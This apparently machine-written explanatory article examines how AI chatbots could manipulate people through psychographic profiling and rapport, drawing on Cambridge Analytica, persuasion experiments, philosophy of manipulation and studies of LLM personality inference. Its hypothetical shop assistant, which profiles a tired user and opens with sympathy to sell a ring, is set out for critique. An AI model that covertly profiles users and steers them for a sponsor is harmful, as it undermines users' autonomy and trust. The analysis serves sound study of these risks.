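# Psychographic microtargeting and rapport-building conversation as tools of AI manipulation

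## What are psychographic microtargeting and rapport-building conversation?

Psychographic microtargeting means choosing or writing a message for a small group or a single person based on their psychological traits, values and motives. Rapport-building conversation creates a felt connection between two parties through attention, positive regard and coordinated replies. Good salespeople have always done some of each by intuition. AI systems that hold fluent conversations can now attempt both together with very many people, which has raised concerns that companies, campaigns or governments will use them for manipulation. Scholars dispute the exact meaning of manipulation, but it is roughly influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. Persuasion is a broader term for any influence by communication that changes a belief, an attitude or an action.

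### From demographics to psychographics

A psychographic profile describes what a person values, fears, enjoys and wants, while a demographic profile records outward facts such as age, sex, education and income. Two 45-year-old women who live on the same street and earn the same salary look almost identical in a demographic table, but one may worry about her pension while the other plans a trek in Nepal, so an insurer would want to address them differently.

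Many profiles use the Big Five, the standard five traits of personality psychology, which psychologists usually measure by questionnaire. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) offers a free questionnaire of fifty short statements, ten for each trait. People rate how accurately each statement describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

| Trait | A high scorer tends to be | Example statement |
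|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious and imaginative | "Have a vivid imagination" |
| Conscientiousness | orderly and reliable | "Get chores done right away" |
| Extraversion | outgoing and talkative | "Am the life of the party" |
| Agreeableness | considerate and cooperative | "Sympathize with others' feelings" |
| Neuroticism | prone to worry and upset | "Get upset easily" |

Some statements count against a trait, as "Don't talk a lot" does for extraversion, so the scorer reverses their ratings, turning a 5 into a 1, before adding up the ten answers for that trait. Each person gets a score between 10 and 50 on each trait, so the Big Five is a set of scales rather than types. Scores are fairly stable over time. For a shorter questionnaire, IPIP lists correlations between 0.62 and 0.75 for scores on these five traits taken a year apart, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

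Psychographics came out of marketing. In 1964 the social scientist Daniel Yankelovich argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that demographics were no longer enough to base a marketing strategy on, and that values, tastes and preferences had more influence on what people bought. In 1978 Arnold Mitchell and colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute launched Values and Lifestyles (VALS), a commercial service that sorted consumers into nine psychological types. According to *The Framework*, an account of the system's origins, Mitchell first wanted to explain the fragmentation of American society in the 1960s, and marketers urged him to turn the system into a selling tool.

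In *Rediscovering Market Segmentation*, Yankelovich and Meer (2006) granted that psychographics could make an audience feel warmly about a brand, but called it "very weak at predicting" what anyone would buy in a given product category. They describe a maker of heating and cooling systems, under the pseudonym "HomeAirCo", whose advertising agency wrote an entertaining campaign around five personality types. Every type contained the same number of HomeAirCo customers, so the company still did not know whom to approach about an upgrade.

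### Cambridge Analytica

The same doubt applies to the best-known political use of the technique. The consultancy group SCL, trading mostly as Cambridge Analytica, worked on the US presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump. It bought most of its data from commercial brokers, but the psychological data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic whose Facebook app paid people a small fee to answer personality and other questions. The app also collected the pages each user had "liked" and, because Facebook then allowed it, the likes of the user's friends. An algorithm trained on this data predicted personality scores for the app's users and for their friends, who had not answered the questions. Kogan and the firm then matched the scores to voter records by name, date of birth and location.

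The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, put the number of app users at about 300,000 worldwide and cited Facebook's estimate that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people. Data on about 30 million registered US voters eventually went to SCL. Consent was poor even among those who took the survey. In a July 2019 complaint, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that almost half of the app's users had at first refused to share their profiles, and that the app then began telling people it would not download their names or other identifying information. It collected their Facebook IDs anyway. In December 2019, the FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had engaged in deceptive practices.

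The firm promised its clients knowledge of every voter. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a reporter in 2015 that it had modelled the personality of every voter in the country, a boast that Miller (2015) used as the title of a post, *We've modeled every personality of every voter in the United States*. Nix illustrated the method with a group of Iowa voters who wanted a law requiring photo ID at polling stations. The NATO Association of Canada's *A Propaganda Machine for the Internet Age, Part III* quotes him as saying that voters in a "Temperamental" group, who dislike commitment, should hear that showing ID is "as easy as buying a case of beer", while "Stoic Traditionalists" should hear that it is part of the privilege of living in a democracy.

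The political scientist Eitan Hersh thought the firm's targeting probably did not work. In *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018), he told the US Senate that campaign models he had studied were wrong about 25 to 30% of the time when they predicted which voters were black or Hispanic. He said personality would be much harder to predict, because it is less stable and only weakly related to Facebook likes. In experiments he ran with a colleague, people who received an appeal meant for another group penalised the candidate, and these losses often cancelled the gains from correct targeting. Hersh knew the firm's methods only from public accounts and attached "a high degree of uncertainty" to his scepticism.

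The ICO, which had seized the firm's computers, reached a similar view. SCL's marketing claimed over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adults, which the regulator thought was probably an exaggeration. It could document that in September 2015 the firm held, among other data, about 500 consumer data points on each of 160 million people, but only ten psychographic data points on each of 30 million. Its investigators found that the firm used mostly off-the-shelf software, that its predictions were likely to be much less accurate for people outside the training data, and that some of its own staff doubted the results. They suspected that some of Kogan's data was used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not establish which data or in which part of the campaign.

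Nix later agreed with the sceptics. In The Spectator's *Meet the real Alexander Nix* (2019), he described the personality algorithm as an experiment that "didn't yield the results" and that the firm dropped early on. Gizmodo reported that Kogan told a Senate hearing the data was "entirely ineffective". Both men had a motive to play down the work by then, and Nix had earlier had a motive to promote it, so the seized records deserve more weight than either man's account. Nobody has published an experiment on the firm's targeting, so its effect has been neither proven nor disproved.

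### A profile that can talk back

An advertiser learns little more from an advertisement than whether someone clicked, but in a conversation the person replies to each message. AI chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which generate replies in natural language using patterns learned from a vast quantity of text. Whoever runs a chatbot can give the model a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions about how to behave. For example, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used one to make a general-purpose assistant argue against each participant's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. On its own, a model has no information about the user at the start of each conversation, so many chatbots also have memory, which is software that stores facts about the user or past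 conversations and feeds them back to the model in later sessions.

Together, these parts allow a four-step loop. For example, a user called Hanna might talk to an assistant run by a shop that sells travel goods. The assistant's system prompt includes an instruction to recommend the shop's sleep-tracking ring where that seems natural.

1. Infer a profile. At one in the morning Hanna asks for a packing list, and mentions that she has slept badly for weeks and dreads Thursday's work trip. The hour, the wording and the wish for a list all suggest someone anxious, orderly and tired. The system need not write this down anywhere for it to shape the replies, and the guess may of course be wrong.
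2. Choose an approach. Reassurance seems likelier to reach a worried person than a discount does, so the assistant opens with sympathy and holds the product back.
3. Converse. It asks what wakes her, takes up her answer in its next question, and finishes the packing list. Then it remarks that some travellers find a sleep-tracking ring helpful. Friendly wording of this kind is warmth, and it may or may not produce rapport.
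4. Update from the replies. Hanna answers that she has owned two such gadgets and given up on both. The assistant drops the ring, suggests earplugs, and saves to memory that she sleeps badly and distrusts devices. Her next conversation starts from there.

Cambridge Analytica's method, as Nix described it, covered the first two steps. A voter who received the wrong message could not correct it, whereas Hanna corrected the assistant in one sentence without meaning to. A sleep clinic could use the same loop entirely for her benefit, so the steps alone are not manipulation.

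Researchers have already built parts of it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, added each participant's starting opinion, and their explanation of it, to some models' prompts. In other conditions they used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes in belief. At each turn it scored 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the participant saw the highest-scoring one.

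### How researchers measure persuasion

If Hanna buys the earplugs, the shop cannot tell whether the conversation persuaded her, because she might have bought some anyway. Researchers deal with this problem by randomly assigning participants to a treatment group, which gets the persuasive message or conversation, or a control group, which does not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so a clear difference between them at the end must come from the treatment.

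Hackenburg and colleagues used the usual design on a large scale. Nearly 77,000 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, held a conversation of two to ten turns with an AI, and rated the statements again. The researchers measured persuasion as the average final rating in the treatment group minus the average final rating in the control group. For example, if both groups start at 48, and the treatment group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is ten percentage points, because two of the treatment group's twelve points would have come anyway, from the news or from second thoughts. The initial ratings make the estimate more precise and let researchers look separately at people who began by disagreeing.

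The meaning of a persuasion result depends on the comparison group and the outcome measured. In the first study of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated a policy stance and were then randomly assigned to an AI or a human persuader. This design measures the AI's advantage over a human persuader, not its effect compared with no persuasion. People can also agree more strongly with a position without acting on it, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) recorded behaviour as well as attitudes, and counted a petition as signed only if the participant had completed every step.

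A ten-point effect is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed sides, though readers often take it that way. Each of the three cases below has ten people, with 50 as the line between opposing a policy and supporting it. The average shift is the same in all three, assuming a control group did not move.

| What happens to the ten people | Average shift | Share who change sides |
|---|---|---|
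| Five rise from 20 to 30, and five from 70 to 80 | 10 points | 0% |
| One rises from 0 to 100, and nine stay put | 10 points | 10% |
| Five rise from 45 to 65, and five stay put | 10 points | 50% |

The average alone cannot distinguish these cases. A modest average shift can change many people's answers to a yes-or-no question if they start close to the dividing line. In one arm of an experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved opinion by an average of 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, about 12% of the scale's length. They then treated one of the three questions behind that score, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot, counting support as a yes and neutral or opposed answers as a no. The share on the chatbot's side was 21 percentage points higher than in the control group.

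When the outcome is a yes or no, the average effect is the net change in the share of people saying yes, but that change can also be measured against a smaller group. If 60% of people would support a policy without a message and 70% support it after one, the average effect is ten percentage points. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) sets out two other measures. One divides the ten points by the 40% who were not already supporters, which means the message won over a quarter of them. The other divides the ten points by the 70% who ended up as supporters, which means about one in seven of them supports the policy because of the message.

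## When is this manipulation, and how does it differ from advertising and content moderation?

An experiment can show that a conversation moved opinion by ten points, but that figure doesn't show whether people heard a good argument or were tricked. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses a common distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. Most philosophers find this definition of manipulation too narrow, because people can also manipulate each other with true statements, or by nagging and sulking. They disagree about a better definition, and whether the conversation between Hanna and the travel shop's assistant counts as manipulation depends on which one is used.

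### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion offers arguments or incentives openly, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but in both cases the target knows what is happening. Manipulation works without the target's awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness such as guilt or a predictable error of judgement. The paper gives the example of a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends openly tempt her with fine martinis and she gives in, she has acted on a bad reason, but they have not manipulated her, because she knew what they were doing. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, they have manipulated her, even though she makes the decision she herself thinks is better.

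An influence can be open without a full explanation of how it works. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether graphic warnings on cigarette packs count as hidden influence unless the government explains the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues answer that ordinary smokers can guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. The influence would be hidden if it violated an assumption people can normally rely on, for instance if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers.

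Hanna knows she is using a shop's assistant, so it should not surprise her when it recommends something the shop sells. She does not know that the shop told it to promote one particular ring, or why it opened with sympathy. When somebody asks what wakes her at night and follows up on her answer, she can normally assume that they want to help her sleep. If the assistant asked in order to prepare a sale, its influence was hidden. A notice above the chat saying that the shop promotes its own products would reveal the motive, but not that sympathy was chosen as a way to sell to her.

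Susser and colleagues add that manipulation, like deception, has to succeed to count as such, whereas lying does not. Hanna turned the ring down, so nobody manipulated her into wanting it, but the shop may still have engaged in what they call a manipulative practice, a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They conclude that Cambridge Analytica engaged in manipulative practices, whatever effect it had on votes, because it set out to exploit voters' weaknesses with messages that voters were unlikely to notice had been tailored to them.

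The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle wrote and revised in 2026, summarises his original account. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice. Manipulating people means trying to make their mental states fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion.

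On this account, the shop's secret instruction matters less than what the assistant does to Hanna's mind. If the assistant leads her to believe that a sleep-tracking ring will cure her bad nights, it gives her a false belief, because the ring only measures sleep. If it warns her that one more bad night could ruin Thursday's trip, it makes her more worried than the situation warrants. But if it describes the ring accurately and leaves her no more anxious than before, it does nothing manipulative, even if it conceals the motive. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the resulting mental state as faulty, as Noggle first held, or whether the state must actually be faulty. The second version is easier to apply to a chatbot because it doesn't require establishing what a language model believes about the ring.

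Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are harder to reconcile with the view that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, because the target may see everything accurately and still give in. Some philosophers therefore treat pressure short of coercion as another form of manipulation. In 2025 Noggle proposed that manipulation always induces a mistake, because people who yield to such pressure mistakenly act against their own better judgement. Hanna would have made that kind of mistake if the assistant had brought up the ring every night until she bought it, even though she still thought it useless.

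Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one of his cases Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether an act was manipulative would depend on whether the victim noticed it, and governments would be tempted to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. Susser and colleagues answer that people who notice an influence and give in have acted on bad reasons or, if they could not resist, have been coerced. That seems a strained description of Zaire's case, since nobody has threatened her or offered her anything.

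By Klenk's own definition, a manipulator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference, because the older word suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

Under this definition, whether the assistant manipulated Hanna depends on why it opened with sympathy. If it did so because a calmer Hanna would explain what wakes her, and it could then give advice that fit, it was not manipulating her. If it did so because sympathy sells rings, it was manipulating her, even if everything it said was true. Hackenburg and colleagues built something close to the second case when they had a model choose whichever candidate reply it predicted would change beliefs most. Such a system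 chooses a well-argued reply only when that reply scores highest. The definition is broad enough to also cover parents who get a small child to do something without explaining why. Klenk accepts this because he does not regard manipulation as wrong by definition.

Chatbots also complicate definitions of manipulation that involve intention. Susser and colleagues require that somebody means to hide the influence, and in Klenk's account the manipulator has aims. The shop wrote the instruction about the ring, but nobody there decided to use sympathy on a tired customer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that AI systems can learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it, for example by imitating human text that contains it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines manipulation without requiring intent.

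According to the Stanford entry, another philosopher, Shlomo Cohen, abandons a strict definition and places cases on a continuum, where they come closer to clear manipulation the more they involve features such as concealment, the exploitation of weaknesses and unwanted effects on the target. This is probably the most useful approach in practice, because each feature needs a different remedy. A notice about the shop's motive would not correct a false belief in the ring's powers, and neither a notice nor an accurate description would change a system that selects its replies by what sells.

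### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes process harm, which comes from how someone exerts influence, from outcome harm, which comes from the result. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making, so it always involves some process harm. Rational persuasion involves none, but either can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI might use good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

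Hanna suffers an outcome harm but no process harm if honest advice leads her to buy earplugs and she then sleeps through her alarm. If an invented statistic frightens her into buying them and she sleeps well, she suffers only a process harm.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation can cost people money, but they consider the threat to people's autonomy, or ability to run their own lives, the deeper injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives a case where a person's welfare and autonomy are hard to separate. A woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would excuse the friend but would still have preferred an honest way of helping her. This suggests that manipulation counts against an act even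 when other considerations outweigh it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports Google DeepMind's experiments, uses the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's replies as a proxy for process harm, and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The second measure is loose because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". They also use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, whereas Klenk considers a good deal of manipulation permissible, so a rate of manipulation means little without the definition used.

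### Why tailoring and warmth need not manipulate

A physics teacher who knows that a pupil plays the guitar may explain waves with a vibrating string. She uses what she knows about him to choose among true explanations, and he can check the one she gives on his own guitar. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in such tailoring and regard some of it as a responsibility. An argument full of jargon that the listener cannot follow would not be rational persuasion, and someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that relate to that history.

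The same knowledge can also help a manipulator choose a method. An anxious person may be easier to frighten, so a manipulator can use a profile that records anxiety to decide whom to frighten. Susser and colleagues likewise treat targeting as making hidden influence more effective and more worrying, rather than as what makes it manipulative.

El-Sayed and colleagues are more wary of rapport, because people listen more readily to someone they trust, whether the argument is good or bad. A therapist's attentive manner helps a client talk about painful things, and the client knows what the sessions are for and can judge over time whether they help. In a sales conversation, the same manner can lower a customer's guard. El-Sayed and colleagues also hold that AI systems have no emotions and form no bonds, so an AI reply that implies affection may deceive the user even if its advice is sound. The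 sympathy Hanna received would carry this risk even if the shop had no ring to sell.

Many conversations contain both kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for the benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. Someone who gave the whole session a single label would overlook either the evidence or the shaming, and the same is true of a long exchange with a chatbot.

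### How a persuasive chatbot differs from an advertisement

The table compares typical cases. An advertisement placed inside a chatbot falls somewhere between the last two columns.

| | Ordinary advertisement | Microtargeted advertisement | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authors the text? | A copywriter, once for everybody | Copywriters or a model produce several versions, and software selects who sees which | A model writes every reply, under instructions from whoever runs it |
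| Is it labelled? | Usually, by its position or a notice | Usually as sponsored, but seldom with the trait behind the selection | Only if the operator chooses or has to; a promotional reply looks like any other |
| Does it adapt to replies? | No | Not during a single viewing, though later advertisements may change | Yes, at every turn |
| What does it learn during contact? | Nothing about the individual | Clicks, viewing time and purchases | Whatever the person says, including worries and objections |
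| Can outsiders inspect it? | Yes, they see the same advertisement | Partly, through public archives | Rarely; the operator holds the record |
| Does the user take it for an adviser? | Seldom | Seldom | Often, because the user came for help |

When Hanna sees the ring in a magazine advertisement, she knows that somebody paid for the page and can discount the praise. But the assistant has just made her a good packing list, so she is more inclined to trust its remark about the ring, even though it earned that trust on a different task.

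Microtargeted advertising can still be worse than much of what chatbots do. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how the company could detect when teenagers felt stressed, defeated or anxious, so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook denied offering tools for such targeting. Susser and colleagues consider the practice, if it took place, clearly manipulative because it is designed to exploit a weakness and few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment. A shop's chatbot that openly recommends the shop's own earplugs is a much milder case.

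### Why content moderation does not reach it

Content moderation means deciding which user posts a platform should remove, label or rank lower. Other people can see a post and report it, a moderator can compare it with a rule, and its author can appeal. A persuasive chatbot writes the content itself, in private, usually for one reader who has no reason to complain.

Takedown rules are therefore of little use here. Hanna would have read the system's reply before anyone could review it, and deleting it would not undo its effect. Most rules would not catch it anyway, because a polite remark that some travellers find a sleep-tracking ring helpful breaks no ordinary content policy. The objection is to why the system selected the remark, and a moderator cannot tell that from the words. AI companies do have policies on what their models may write, such as bans on encouraging self-harm, and El-Sayed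 and colleagues think these work well in clear-cut cases. They work less well when the harm depends on the reader. Encouragement to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

Ad libraries are public archives in which platforms such as Meta and Google list advertisements they have carried, so that journalists and rival campaigns can notice when a sponsor makes contradictory promises to different groups. These archives depend on having a fixed advertisement to store, but a chatbot writes new text for each person, and publishing that text would also reveal private details, such as a person's insomnia. A useful archive for chatbots would have to record what stays the same across conversations, above all the sponsor's instructions and the measure the system uses to select replies. Outsiders would also need to test the system, because instructions do not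 determine everything a model writes.

### Hasn't advertising always been personal and emotional?

Critics of advertising made similar charges long before chatbots. In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), the journalist Vance Packard accused the industry of exploiting people's hidden weaknesses. A year later the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared its target to a man whose demons made him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash another. The Stanford entry also cites Robert Arrington, who argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips, who in 1997 gathered a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimated its power. If emotion and tailoring were enough to make influence manipulative, most selling would be manipulative, and AI would not add a new kind of manipulation.

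The technologist Louis Rosenberg sees the novelty in AI's ability to adapt to a person during a conversation. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) presented conversational AI as a threat to people's control over their own beliefs. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a feedback loop much like the one in Hanna's conversation, in which an AI tries to influence one person, detects the reaction and adjusts its tactics. Rosenberg compares it to a thermostat, because the sponsor sets a target and the AI keeps measuring and correcting until it gets there. A brochure cannot adjust to its reader, and Rosenberg remarks that every salesperson knows a conversation sells better than a brochure.

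That last remark partly supports the sceptics, since salespeople have always run the same loop. Rosenberg's better argument is that customers could once read the salesperson and adapt too. A person can learn to read a car dealer's face and recognise his tricks on the second visit. The emotion in an AI's voice or wording gives no such clues, and a company can record which tactics worked on a customer and reuse them through what looks like a new character every time.

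All this is a forecast, and much of it concerns augmented-reality glasses that could watch a wearer's pupils, posture and breathing. The shop's assistant has only Hanna's words and the time of night. The thermostat comparison also leaves out that people can object, as Hanna did. Rosenberg wants regulators to ban real-time loops in which an AI optimises its persuasive impact. The ban would have to depend on what the system is optimising, as Klenk's definition does, because an assistant that could not adjust to replies could not help with a packing list either.

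The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives more weight to scale. He uses the word "hypersuasion" for AI influence that is relentless, cheap, always available and tailored to individuals who spend more and more of their lives online, and he thinks it exceeds earlier forms of influence in depth and reach. Small effects can add up to more at scale, even though scale does not make any one conversation manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that a low level of harm to each individual may amount to a large harm to society.

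Simon doubts that the reach will be so great. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting people's attention is much harder. That is a serious obstacle for a campaign whose chatbot voters must choose to open, but less of one for an assistant that people already use every day. Hanna, for example, started the conversation herself.

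## How much can an AI system learn about a person's psychology?

The travel shop's assistant guessed that Hanna was anxious and orderly from a packing list, a remark about sleep and the time of night, though she never described her personality to it. Personality researchers call such clues behavioural residue, meaning traces people leave without intending to describe themselves. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* gives browsing histories, language patterns and smartphone data as examples, but the term also covers physical traces. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a study in which observers rated people they had not met by looking round their empty offices, and neat offices were associated with conscientiousness.

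### Learning from Facebook likes

The best-known early system predicted personal traits from Facebook likes. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from over 58,000 volunteers who had shared their likes, given demographic details and taken psychological tests.

1. Build a table with a row for each person and a column for each of about 55,000 things that people had liked. A cell contains 1 if the person liked the thing and 0 otherwise.
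2. Compress the table. A technique called singular value decomposition replaces the 55,000 columns with 100 components, each of which sums up likes that tend to occur together. One component might separate fans of heavy metal and horror films from fans of gospel music and baking.
3. Take people whose test scores are known, and find the weights on the 100 components that best predict those scores.
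4. Apply the same weights to somebody who has never taken the test.

These steps don't require a psychological theory, or even an obvious link between the like and the trait. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. The figure was 95% for pairs of one African American and one white American, and 88% for pairs of one gay man and one straight man. Telling two such people apart is easier than labelling everybody in a population correctly.

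Personality traits vary by degree, so researchers usually report a correlation, r, between the inferred score and the person's questionnaire score, where 0 means no relation. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) found an average r of 0.56 for computer predictions from Facebook likes and 0.49 for ratings by the person's Facebook friends. The result became famous as proof that a computer could know people better than their friends did. Other studies have mostly found weaker correlations. A meta-analysis of research on digital traces, cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. A second meta-analysis found an average of about 0.3.

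### Language models that need no training examples

Kosinski's method needs thousands of people who have both shared their data and taken a test. An LLM can do without this data because it has already learned from its training text how people write and how others describe them. Peters and Matz (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, using 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire and donated their Facebook posts. They gave each person's latest 200 posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in batches of 20, with a short prompt asking for a rating from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. They repeated every request three times and averaged the answers.

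GPT-4's ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.31 on average, and GPT-3.5's at 0.27. Earlier models trained specifically on Facebook posts had averaged 0.37, so the general-purpose models were a little less accurate, but they needed only a prompt of a few sentences. Much of their accuracy came from only the first 20 posts, or about 340 words.

People write differently to a chatbot than to their friends, and a request to fix a spreadsheet may reveal little about their character. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) therefore collected 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict their traits. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reported accuracy of up to 60% for traits such as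 agreeableness and emotional stability. This is the best result rather than the average, and it would be modest if the model chose between two equally common categories but much better if it chose among three.

Spoken interviews have given weaker results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on transcripts from 518 US adults, who had talked about recent emotional and social experiences and filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire in the same session. The best model, GPT-4.1 Mini, reached a correlation of 0.25 for conscientiousness, and no model got above 0.15 on any other trait. Asking the models to reason step by step did not make them more accurate. In a further test with GPT-4o mini, 100 tokens of text (roughly 75 words) were nearly useless for most traits, and 1,000 tokens gave the best correlations, with no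 further gain from the full transcript.

The results from these interviews probably understate what current systems can do. The researchers used small or medium-sized models that newer ones have long since surpassed, and they removed punctuation and cut filler phrases and repeated words, which may reveal something about a speaker. But better models would still be limited, because some of what a questionnaire measures may not show up in an hour of conversation.

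### What a correlation buys

A correlation of 0.4 sounds like 40% accuracy, but it isn't a percentage of anything. A more intuitive measure is how often the inference puts a person on the correct side of the median, for example in the more anxious or the less anxious half of the population. If the inferred and true scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, the chance is

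1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula comes from a geometric argument. If we rescale both scores to have a median of 0 and a spread of 1, and call the inferred score X, then the true score is Y = rX + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is the part of the trait that the inference doesn't capture. We can plot each person as a point with coordinates X and Z. Because X and Z are independent and equally spread, the points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. People with X above 0 fill one half of the plane, and people with Y above 0 fill another half, rotated from the first by an angle of arccos(r). The inference is wrong for people who fall in only one of these halves. They occupy two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r), out of a full circle of 2π, so the chance of an error is arccos(r)/π. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

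| Basis for the inference | r | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 0 | 50% |
| Interview transcripts, best trait (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.25 | 58% |
| Facebook posts read by GPT-4, average (Peters and Matz) | 0.31 | 60% |
| Digital traces, extraversion (pooled studies) | 0.40 | 63% |
| Facebook likes, average (Youyou and colleagues) | 0.56 | 69% |
| The person's own answers a year earlier (IPIP) | 0.62 to 0.75 | 71% to 77% |

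The last row is a useful comparison because even people's own questionnaire answers put them in the wrong half about a quarter of the time when they retake the test a year later.

An r of 0.4 is poor for judging one person but can still be useful to a campaign that contacts millions. If the campaign picks the tenth of voters with the highest inferred neuroticism, then, under the same assumptions, about 27% of them belong to the most neurotic tenth, compared with 10% of a random sample. A complete profile is less reliable. If r is 0.4 for each of the five traits and the errors are unrelated, the system puts a person in the correct half on all five only about 10% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing.

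### Location, income and other private facts

LLMs are better at inferring facts about a person than at inferring personality. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had models infer attributes such as location, age, sex and income from people's social media comments, and GPT-4 was right up to 85% of the time. In their best-known example, a commuter complains about waiting for a hook turn, a manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. Local slang can also reveal a region, and a job and a city together suggest a salary range. The models came close to the accuracy of human experts at about a hundredth of the cost and in far less time, which makes it affordable to profile everybody and not just the one person a determined investigator could always have profiled.

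The gap between 85% and the modest figures for personality probably exists because one mention of a hook turn can settle which city someone lives in, while no single sentence settles how agreeable they are. Income falls somewhere in between. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted it from the likes and posts of 2,623 Americans with an r of up to 0.43, which rose to 0.49 when they added demographic data.

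Chat histories contain a great deal of this material. University at Buffalo's *Real-time privacy leak detection could make AI chats safer* (2026) warns that casual questions can reveal travel plans, opinions and personal circumstances. The shop learns from Hanna's packing list, for example, that she will be away from home on Thursday. The 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their ChatGPT histories for *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) averaged about 160 conversations each. The researchers' software replaced names and places with generic labels, but such cleaning leaves much of the subject matter and phrasing from which a model can draw conclusions.

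A model may infer things about its user even when nobody asks it to. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum post, describes experiments with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes estimated which of four age groups the model associated with the user. When a different user took over halfway through a conversation without saying so, the estimate usually changed to match the new user within one or two turns.

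### Asking instead of waiting

The systems described so far worked from whatever people happened to write, but a chatbot can also ask questions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) compared GPT-4 chatbots with different instructions. One that behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant inferred personality with an average r of 0.12. One that aimed for natural conversation reached 0.22, and one instructed to draw out information relevant to personality reached 0.44. By the formula above, these correlations correspond to placing 54%, 57% and 65% of people on the correct side of the median. Participants found the probing chatbot just as natural and pleasant as the conversational one, so they had little reason to become guarded.

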